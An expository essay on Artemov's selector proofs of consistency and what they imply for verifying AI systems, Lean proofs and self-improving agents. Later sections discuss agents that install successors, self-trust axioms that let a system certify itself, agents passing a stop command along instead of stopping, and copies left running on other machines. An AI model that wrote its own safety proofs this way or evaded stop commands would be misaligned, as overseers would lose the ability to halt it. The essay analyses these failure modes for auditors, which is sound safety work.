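PA proves every sentence in the schema, because it can check each number. But our reason for believing that all these proofs exist might come from outside PA, so Artemov adds a requirement from David Hilbert, who launched the search for consistency proofs in the 1920s. Hilbert wanted an operation that turns any derivation into a special form, and a proof that the operation always succeeds and that no derivation in that form can prove a contradiction.

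### Selector proofs

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, turns Hilbert's idea into a general definition. Let F₀, F₁, F₂, … be a list of sentences that a program can print in order. A selector proof of the list in PA has two parts:

- The selector is a primitive recursive function s whose value s(n) should code a PA proof of Fₙ.
- The verifier is an ordinary PA proof of ∀x Prf(s(x), Fₓ), which states that the selector always works.

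Both parts are finite, and a program can check them.

Artemov argues that mathematicians have long used such proofs without naming them. One example is the proof of complete induction, which says that if a property ψ holds of x whenever it holds of every smaller number, then ψ holds of every number. No single sentence of PA expresses this for all formulas ψ. The textbook proof shows how to prove it for any given ψ, by applying ordinary induction to "ψ holds of every number below x".

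Another example answers a question that Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, asked in 2021. The theory PA^ω has all the axioms of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, where each theory after PA adds an axiom stating that the one before is consistent. Any derivation in PA^ω is finite, so it uses only the axioms of PA+n for some n. Since PA^ω has an axiom stating that PA+n is consistent, it proves that this derivation does not end in 0=1. This method is a selector proof, in PA^ω, of the consistency schema for PA^ω, even though PA^ω cannot prove the single sentence Con(PA^ω).

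Because the definition names the function s, a program can check whether s(x) codes a proof of Fₓ. The verifier's conclusion is therefore Π1, and the theory that proves it only has to be consistent for the conclusion to be true. The vaguer sentence ∀x □Fₓ, "every Fₓ has a proof", is Π2, so the theory has to be Σ1-sound to ensure that it is true. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves ∀x □Fₓ for every list, even a list of false sentences.

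### Checking a derivation line by line

For PA itself, the selector uses the truth definitions that Pudlák used to shorten bounded consistency proofs. Let Trₙ be the one for sentences up to the nth level of complexity, measured here by how often their quantifiers alternate. Given a derivation D, the selector does the following:

1. It finds an n large enough for every formula in D.
2. It writes a PA proof that each axiom in D satisfies Trₙ.
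3. It works through D and extends this to a PA proof that every line satisfies Trₙ, since the rules of inference lead from true formulas to true formulas.
4. It adds a PA proof that 0=1 does not satisfy Trₙ.
5. It concludes that 0=1 is not a line of D.

If a number d does not code a derivation at all, s(d) is simply the calculation that shows this. Each step is mechanical and needs only loops whose length is known in advance, so s is primitive recursive. PA can also follow the argument that the steps always succeed, which gives the verifier:

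∀x Prf(s(x), ¬Prf(x, 0=1)).

The truth definition has to change with the derivation. If there were a single formula that PA could prove true of every line of every derivation and false of 0=1, then PA could prove that no derivation contains 0=1. That statement is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Compact and non-compact proofs

An ordinary PA proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of PA's induction axioms. The proofs that a selector produces can use more and more of these axioms as x grows. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls a selector proof compact if there is a finite set W of PA's axioms such that PA proves that s(x) is always a proof from W. The consistency proof is non-compact because, as the formulas in D become more complex, the proofs about their truth definitions need further induction axioms.

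*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that, for a list F(0), F(1), F(2), … of instances of one formula, PA has a compact selector proof exactly when it proves ∀x F(x). If PA proves ∀x F(x), the proof uses a finite set W of axioms, and substituting n gives a proof of F(n) from W. Conversely, for any particular finite set W of its axioms, PA can prove that every instance of F that follows from W is true. PA can therefore infer ∀x F(x) from the statement that every F(x) has a proof from W.

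When F(x) is "x does not code a PA proof of 0=1", the general sentence is Con(PA). Gödel's theorem therefore rules out all compact selector proofs of the consistency schema but doesn't rule out non-compact ones. Artemov presents this as the answer to the logician Lev Beklemishev's question about which consistency proofs the theorem prohibits.

Selector proofs also add no new theorems to PA. Let k be the value of s(n) for some actual number n. PA proves Prf(k, Fₙ), and it also proves Prf(k, Fₙ) → Fₙ, as it does for any particular number k. Gödel had already noticed this second fact in a 1938 lecture, published in 1995. So PA proves Fₙ by ordinary means. By contrast, Joseph Shoenfield's 1959 version of the ω-rule adds theorems. It infers ∀x F(x) whenever some program lists proofs of all the instances, and with this rule PA would prove Con(PA).

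### Set theory, and the limit at PA + Con(PA)

*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the method from arithmetic to the set theory ZF and to any extension of ZF in the same language whose axioms a program can list. Given a derivation, the selector collects the finitely many axioms that the derivation uses. For each finite set of its own axioms, ZF proves that the set is consistent, and a program can write out these proofs. The selector uses the proof for the collected axioms to show that the derivation does not end in 0=1. Grobner notes that Pudlák's short proofs of bounded consistency already contain proofs of the individual sentences in the schema.

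Gadsby determines how far the method reaches for "never" claims. If F is a checkable property, PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly when PA proves

Con(PA) → ∀x F(x).

Suppose PA proves this implication. Then PA also proves, by cases, that F(x) has a proof for every x. If F(x) is true, a calculation proves it. If F(x) is false, the implication shows that PA is inconsistent, so PA proves everything, including F(x). A program can therefore search for the proof. Conversely, suppose PA has a selector proof of the list. If some F(x) were false, PA would both prove and refute it, so PA would be inconsistent.

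PA, then, has a selector proof of a "never" claim exactly when PA + Con(PA) has an ordinary proof of it. This is why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov in 2019. If PA had one, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency. PA does prove each sentence in that consistency schema separately, but it cannot verify that any one program always finds the proofs. It can verify such a program for some weaker extensions, such as PA with the slow consistency axiom.

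Selector proofs also cover some claims that programs halt. PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, but it has a selector proof of the list "the sequence from 0 ends", "the sequence from 1 ends" and so on. Gadsby finds a limit here too, with F_ε₀, a function that grows faster than any function PA can prove total. PA has a selector proof that F_ε₀ gives a value for every input, but no selector proof that applying F_ε₀ twice always gives a value.

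### A selector that cannot fail

A much simpler selector also proves the consistency schema. Given x, it checks whether x codes a PA proof of 0=1. If not, it outputs the calculation that shows this. If so, it extends that proof to a proof that x does *not* code a proof of 0=1, since everything follows from a contradiction. PA easily proves that this selector always works.

The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck based an objection on this in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). Heck considers the statement that a theory proves, for each n, that n does not code a contradiction in that theory. By the two cases above, a weak fragment of PA proves this statement about every theory that contains some basic arithmetic, including the inconsistent theory PA + 0=1. Artemov objected that the statement was not his real proposal. In a later post, Heck replied that the argument in Artemov's paper was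 just an informal proof of that statement.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, answers that the selector has to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. Formalising that argument in PA then only shows that it uses no outside assumptions. The simple selector fails this test because it would produce its proof even for an x that really was a contradiction. Deciding what counts as genuine takes informal judgement, but Artemov points out that the usual view does too. Rosser defined a kind of proof that counts only if no earlier proof reaches the opposite conclusion. PA can prove that 0=1 has no proof of this kind, but logicians reject that sentence as a statement of consistency because of what it means.

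This is a reasonable defence of the argument with truth definitions as mathematics, but it doesn't make the resulting selector proof a better test of a theory. Artemov's 2024 paper extends the construction to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, without assuming that the theory is consistent. Take PA + 0=1 and the derivation whose only line is the axiom 0=1. The selector produces a proof that 0=1 satisfies the truth definition, because it is an axiom, and a proof that it does not, because PA refutes it. From these it derives that the derivation does not contain 0=1, and the result is a correct proof in PA + 0=1. Grobner's selector also succeeds there, because an inconsistent theory proves that every finite set of its axioms is consistent.

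The table compares what three theories prove about their own proofs.

| Statement | PA | PA + ¬Con(PA) | PA + 0=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "n does not code a proof of 0=1", for each actual n | Proves it | Proves it | Proves it |
| "s(x) always proves that x does not code a proof of 0=1" | Proves it | Proves it | Proves it |
| "No x codes a proof of 0=1" | Neither proves nor refutes it | Refutes it | Proves and refutes it |
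| Is the theory consistent? | Yes | Yes | No |

PA + ¬Con(PA) thus has a selector proof of its own consistency but also proves its own inconsistency. This is the same ω-inconsistency as before, except that a single program now supplies the proofs for all instances. Artemov acknowledges in the 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

### What Con(PA) means

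Heck (2019), in *Forward*, rejects the starting point, arguing that nonstandard models have nothing to do with what Con(PA) means. Its variable ranges over the ordinary numbers, and on that reading it is true exactly when PA is consistent. We read the formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, in the same way. Nonstandard models matter only to whether PA can prove the sentence. Heck adds that the Paris–Harrington theorem, a true statement about finite sets, also fails in some models of PA, and asks whether its usual formal version is inadequate too. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, objects instead that logicians have long known similar results about finite parts of ZF and PA, and sees no new philosophical insight in this one.

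Artemov agrees that Con(PA) expresses consistency correctly when we interpret it over the standard numbers. The disagreement is over which interpretation matters when we ask what PA proves. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), Artemov argues for the schema by showing that PA is consistent if and only if every sentence in the schema holds, and then formalises this argument in PA.

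The formal version seems to favour Heck. In it, "PA is consistent" becomes Con(PA), and "every sentence in the schema holds" becomes a single sentence that uses a truth definition. PA proves that the two are equivalent, so it can't prove the second one either, although it does prove that every sentence in the schema has a proof. Artemov's claim therefore depends on counting this last result as a proof of the whole schema. Artemov's fallback is that if we reject the schema as well as Con(PA), Gödel's theorem leaves open whether PA can prove its consistency, but this again assumes that Con(PA) is the wrong sentence for expressing consistency.

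### Can an AI system verify itself this way?

In the 2026 survey, Artemov writes that these results remove a perceived logical barrier to AI systems and theorem provers that verify themselves. He also uses the results against the Lucas–Penrose argument that human minds surpass machines because a person can see that a theory is consistent, while a machine using that theory cannot prove it.

The main example is a "never" claim. Suppose PA proves that a pump's pressure never exceeds its limit. If the pressure exceeded the limit in some actual cycle n, PA could prove this by calculation, and combining the two proofs would give a derivation k of 0=1. According to Artemov, the selector proof rules out any such k, so PA can certify its own "never" claims without relying on a stronger theory or the standard model.

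A reader who follows the selector proof as mathematics and accepts each step as true can draw this conclusion. But that reader accepts induction for formulas of every complexity, and so already has good reason to think PA is consistent. A program that only checks the selector proof gets no evidence of consistency, because even if k existed, the selector would still output a correct PA proof that k is not a contradiction.

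An agent that holds an actual PA proof of a "never" claim can already accept the claim once it has checked the proof. Artemov's construction also lets the agent show within PA that every line of the proof is true, using a truth definition of the right level and without adding Con(PA) as an axiom. The agent learns no new facts about the pump, because selector proofs add no theorems.

A selector proof gives less assurance for "eventually" claims, because each instance is a Σ1 sentence, and a consistent theory can prove false Σ1 sentences. For example, the faulty pump controller never shuts down, but PA + ¬Con(PA) has a selector proof of the list "shutdown request 0 succeeds", "shutdown request 1 succeeds" and so on.

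Proofs that nobody has found yet are harder to trust. Suppose an agent that uses PA wants to install a successor that will change the pump's settings only when it finds a PA proof that the pressure will then never exceed the limit. Gadsby gives an example of a selector that supplies, for every x and every sentence φ, a PA proof of Prf(x, φ) → φ. So the agent knows that PA can also derive the conclusion of any proof the successor finds. But to approve the successor in advance, the agent needs the general principle □φ → φ for the successor's safety claims, and by Löb's theorem PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ.

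Selector proofs therefore do not help the agent if it may act only on ordinary PA proofs. Its designer could relax the rule and let it approve a successor when it has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), …, where F(n) is "the pressure is below the limit in cycle n". A consistent PA has no false Π1 theorems, so PA can prove that if PA is consistent, this successor never lets the pressure exceed the limit. By Gadsby's result, PA then has the required selector proof, and the agent approves the successor.

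That is a real gain, but the designer could get it more simply by adding Con(PA) as an axiom, because the relaxed rule accepts exactly the "never" claims that PA + Con(PA) proves. The gain also lasts for only one step. A successor that follows the relaxed rule is as reliable as PA + Con(PA), and PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. The agent can therefore use this argument to approve only a successor that follows the stricter rule, which is the same limitation as with the list of ever weaker theories that runs out. Using selectors to prove that other selectors work does not help, because Gadsby shows that anything proved this way already has an ordinary selector proof.

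A rule that let the agent infer ∀x F(x) from any selector proof in its own theory T would make T inconsistent. The selector that cannot fail gives T a selector proof of its consistency schema, the rule would turn this into a proof of Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent T proves Con(T). Artemov's system avoids this by never drawing the general conclusion, but an agent needs that conclusion before it can leave its successor unsupervised. If the agent instead stays in place and checks each proof before the successor acts on it, PA is enough.

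## Verified AI systems and machine-checked proofs (2023 to 2026)

Some researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before running it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so under their plan an untrusted AI could search for the proof and a short program that people understand could check it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, sets out a general scheme with three parts: a world model that predicts how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

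*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several ways to build verified AI systems, and allows the guarantee to be a probability rather than a certainty. Researchers could turn part of what a learned system knows into ordinary code and verify the code. Only some knowledge may be suitable, since a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother. Researchers could also build large systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware. The world model is a harder problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it, so that one can reason formally about the symbolic version and measure how far it departs from the truth.

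### Guarantees with probabilities

The earlier distinction between "never" and "eventually" claims also applies to probabilities. Let pₙ be the world model's probability that the agent causes harm within its first n steps, and suppose a program can calculate each pₙ exactly as a fraction. Then "the chance that the agent ever causes harm is at most one in a million" means that every pₙ is at most one in a million, which is a Π1 claim.

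Replacing "at most" with "below" changes the claim's logical form. The numbers pₙ could all be below one in a million and still approach it, so the stricter claim means that for some k, every pₙ is at most one in a million minus 1/k. Even a Σ1-sound theory can prove false sentences of this form. However, a theory that proves the stricter claim also proves the weaker one, which is then true if the theory is consistent.

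| Guarantee | Form | What the theory needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sends data outside the network | Π1 | Consistency |
| The chance of harm in the first billion steps is at most one in a million | A finite calculation | Consistency |
| The chance of harm at any time is at most one in a million | Π1 | Consistency |
| The chance of harm at any time is below one in a million | "for some k, for every n" | More than Σ1-soundness |
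| The chance that the agent eventually finishes is above 99% | Σ1 | Σ1-soundness |
| The agent eventually obeys every stop command | Π2 | Σ1-soundness |

The form of a claim also matters when engineers combine verified parts. Suppose one team proves in PA + Con(PA) that a planner never exceeds its budget, and another proves in PA + ¬Con(PA) that a payment module never pays a bill twice. The two theories contradict each other, but each is consistent, so both "never" claims are true. "Eventually" claims are harder to combine, even when they are true. If the planner and the payment module each wait for the other's answer before giving their own, neither ever answers, even though both work as designed.

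### What a Lean proof rests on

Many recent machine-checked proofs use Lean, whose logic is far stronger than PA. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, ask what a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture would establish. The conjecture is that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, which makes it a Π2 sentence. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the set theory ZFC∞ is. ZFC∞ adds to ZFC the axioms that there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, at least two, and so on.

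For a Π2 sentence this is not enough. Bresolin and Mamino note that ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent if ZFC is, but a proof in that theory would convince few people. They therefore prove that Lean and ZFC∞ have the same theorems in the language of second-order arithmetic. Any one proof in ZFC∞ uses only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Lean can construct a model of ZFC with that many and prove that the model's whole numbers match Nat, Lean's own whole numbers. Lean can therefore prove about Nat whatever ZFC∞ proves about the whole numbers. The converse uses a model of Lean inside set theory. Rute (2025) had raised the question in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* on the Lean community's forum, where other members sketched much the same argument.

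Lean is therefore Σ1-sound if and only if ZFC∞ is. Matching the two kinds of number is essential because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). In that model the search for a contradiction in ZFC ends, although for Nat it never does. If a specification takes its "numbers" from some model of set theory instead of Nat, a correct Lean proof of it may establish nothing about real runs.

Bresolin and Mamino work from Carneiro's 2019 description of Lean's logic. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that the current version, Lean 4, extended the logic in ways that the 2019 soundness proof does not directly cover.

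Authors can also add their own axioms. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, and for ordinary mathematics the list usually contains at most three, none of which is about provability. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one concerns equivalence classes.

An axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones can make a proof worthless. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) presented a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used an option that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. For a one-byte piece of a text at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition gave the empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from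 which any statement can be proved. Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, worked correctly, and the printed list of axioms included the extra one.

The kernel is a program and may have bugs, so users also run independent checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes two attempts to build a checker that nobody would have to take on trust. The first justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. Every proof it accepted would have been reliable, but this would have shown little about the checker as a whole, much as PA proves Prf(n, φ) → φ for each n separately. The extra bookkeeping also made it too slow. Breitner then built con-leche, which comes with a single proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

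If the general proof covers all of Lean's logic, it implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem it must assume something that Lean cannot prove. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) accordingly describes the proof as relative to set theory. The claim that con-leche never accepts a proof of 0=1 is Π1, so the set theory only has to be consistent for its proof of the claim to be reliable. The set theory has to be Σ1-sound to guarantee that con-leche is right whenever it accepts a proof that a program halts, because this claim is Π2.

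### Three results from 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of primes. It states that apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function is zero has real part 1/2. This does not look like a claim about whole numbers, but Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that it holds exactly if, for every n ≥ 1,

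σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · log H,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. If the inequality failed for some n, a sufficiently precise calculation would reveal it, so the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. The proof of the equivalence is ordinary mathematics, which Lean's logic can carry out. The hypothesis is therefore true if Lean's logic is consistent, even if some of its assumptions about infinite sets are false.

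The statement, the axioms and the checking still had to be verified. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had already examined. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends on only the three standard axioms. Nanoda, a checker written independently in another programming language, accepted the proof after 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted the proof's 1.5 million declarations in just over three minutes. Both programs read an exported file that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the Lean sources could not interfere with them.

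The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map is given by polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, then the map has an inverse that is also given by polynomials. In July 2026, Terence Tao discussed an AI-found counterexample in three dimensions in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, and noted that it is extremely quick to verify. One expands the determinant to check that it is a nonzero constant, then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place. "There is a counterexample" is a Σ1 sentence, so someone who had only a proof of it would need to know that the theory used in the proof is Σ1-sound. With the map itself, ordinary calculation is enough, and there is no need to trust Lean or ZFC.

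The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that you can walk along the edges of any polyhedron from one corner to any other in at most some fixed polynomial number of steps in the number of faces. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof, which shows that for every k there is a polyhedron with n faces and two corners more than nᵏ steps apart. Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the disproof passed verification in Lean.

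No single polyhedron can show this, because a large enough k always allows for it. A program can check any one polyhedron with rational coordinates, and only these matter here, so the theorem is Π2 and the logic has to be Σ1-sound. In a consistent theory that isn't Σ1-sound, the "polyhedron" for some k might have a nonstandard number of faces, and there might be no actual polyhedron for that k. By Bresolin and Mamino's theorem, anyone who accepts what ZFC∞ proves about whole numbers can accept the Lean proof. A stricter reader could ask for a program that constructs the polyhedron for each k, and a proof in PA that the program always finishes. The remaining claim, that each polyhedron it constructs has the required distance, is Π1.

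### A verifier that sees only a finite window

These theorems concern fixed mathematical objects, but an AI system may change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can certify a general system as permanently safe if it can rewrite itself. One theorem describes a system that violates the safety property at every stage and is still certified by a verifier each time.

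Suppose the verifier tests version t of the system on the inputs 0 to t, and version t behaves correctly on those inputs but incorrectly on all larger ones. Every version then passes its tests but is unsafe. The same construction works against any verifier that tests the system on a finite set of inputs, if a program can compute that set in advance and the verifier approves whenever it finds no errors.

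Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem for a separate result, not for this argument. The theorem says that no program can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The separate result is that for some kinds of self-modification, no program can always tell whether the next change will preserve the system's safety status. Nonstandard models appear only in a preliminary discussion of which logic to use, and they would produce a different kind of failure. One more test would catch version 100, which misbehaves on input 101, but no test, however long, would refute the false theorem that the pump controller eventually shuts down.

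The conclusion depends heavily on defining a verifier as something that may observe a program's behaviour but may not read the program. Gumbau Mezquita defends this definition by arguing that no algorithm can finish inspecting infinitely many inputs. But a proof can cover infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them. For example, if a program's last step replaces any output above 10 with 10, a proof of a few lines shows that it never outputs more than 10.

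Suppose that "incorrectly" means outputting 11, and that a checker requires a PA proof that the output never exceeds 10. Version 100 outputs 11 on input 101, so PA, being consistent, cannot prove it safe, and the checker rejects it. If every new version must pass the same checker before it runs, and no version can alter the checker, then every version that runs is safe as long as PA is consistent.

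Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement, which engineers call proof-carrying code, and objects that the system must stop and wait after each change and cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Both drawbacks are real, and Rice's theorem implies that any such checker will reject some safe versions, but this is very different from certifying an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita adds that renewed certification has no general guarantee of correctness. However, a correct checker and a consistent theory do guarantee correctness for claims that something will never happen.

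According to the same work, a verifier based on a formal theory will either fail to certify some safe systems or be inconsistent and issue false certificates. For "eventually" claims, a verifier based on a consistent theory can also issue false certificates, as one based on PA + ¬Con(PA) does.

### How verified software has failed

The documented failures of verified software have more ordinary causes. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) criticises Cryspen's verified library for ML-KEM, an encryption method that the US government standardised in FIPS 203. It alleges that the library's formal specification computes a different function from the one in the standard, and had done so since August 2024. If so, completing every proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong function. It also alleges that Cryspen had told the verification tool to accept the relevant module without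 proof, while listing it as verified on its status page. This is one side of a dispute, and Cryspen has published a response to its critics.

In a second case, ten AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that an AI agent attacked the program with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did crash the archive reader, about which nothing had been proved, with a 156-byte file that falsely declared an enormous size.

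The same experiment uncovered an error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n is close to 2⁶⁴, the limit of what the machine can handle, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the program writes far past the end of the space it reserved. The proofs were correct for a machine on which this overflow could not happen, but the program ran on one where it could.

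For an AI agent, the world model has to cover much more than computer memory. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe to use. Errors in what the agent observes, remembers or learns from feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model is updated.

Proof checkers have also failed, although *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple number process always reaches 1. The Lean 4 kernel accepted the disproof. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel had skipped a check on part of a definition. An older version of nanoda,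 an independent checker, made that check but accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. The developers posted a fix within an hour of the report, and the release notes from Lean (2026) advise anyone who may face malicious proofs to update the independent checker as well. Later notes from Lean describe a memory error that someone could have extended into a proof of a contradiction on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

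| Source of the error | Documented case | Claims at risk | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The ML-KEM library (disputed) | All | Comparing it with the published standard |
| Model of the machine or the world | Overflow in Lean's runtime | All | Testing the real system |
| Checking program | The Collatz "disproof" | All | A second, independent checker |
| False axiom in a consistent theory | Only theories built as examples | "Eventually" claims and more complex ones | Asking for a witness or a deadline |

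A bug that lets a checker accept 0=1 is worse in one respect than a false axiom, because consistency no longer protects "never" claims. But the bug is easier to find, because a second checker may catch it, whereas proofs that use a false axiom contain no invalid steps for any checker to catch.

For now, someone with a limited budget for assurance should spend most of it on the first three rows. There is no particular reason to suspect that the standard axioms of Lean or ZFC prove false halting claims. There is more reason to worry about axioms concerning an agent's successors, because in Herreshoff's chain, the axioms that let each agent trust the next were enough to prove, falsely, that one of the agents would press the button. Such axioms would be useful to an AI that writes both its successor and the successor's safety proof.

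### Checking one claim about an agent

Suppose a company runs a software agent that installs improved versions of itself. The company announces a Lean proof that the agent eventually stops whenever an operator sends a stop command.

This is a Π2 claim, so Lean's logic together with any added axioms has to be Σ1-sound. An auditor should therefore read the list of axioms next. It might contain the usual three and a fourth, which says that whatever the next version proves is true. The auditor should also read the theorem's conditions, because the command that prints axioms will not list assumptions made there, such as "if the next version's proofs are correct". If the list shows that the proof relies on compiled code, the company should replace that step with one the kernel can check.

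The fourth axiom is a self-trust axiom. If the next version uses the same theory, including this axiom, then by Löb's theorem the theory proves everything and the certificate is worthless. If each version has its own theory, as in Herreshoff's chain, the theories may all be consistent while each version installs the next and passes the stop command on to it, as the agents did with the button. A selector proof of the kind Artemov proposes would not rule this out. The company should try to prove the theorem without the fourth axiom, or with a weaker one that covers only the next version's "never" claims.

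The auditor can also ask for a deadline, such as a proof that the agent stops within 10,000 steps of any command. The auditor can trust this proof if the theory is consistent, even if the trust axiom is false, because a consistent theory cannot prove the claim when the versions merely pass the command along. If the deadline depends on what the agent is doing, the auditor also needs a proof, in PA for example, that the program calculating the deadline always gives an answer. For a single past command, the auditor only needs a witness, which is the step in the log at which the agent stopped.

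Even with a deadline, someone has to confirm that "stopped" includes any copies the agent has started on other machines, and that 10,000 steps in the model take a known length of time on the real hardware.
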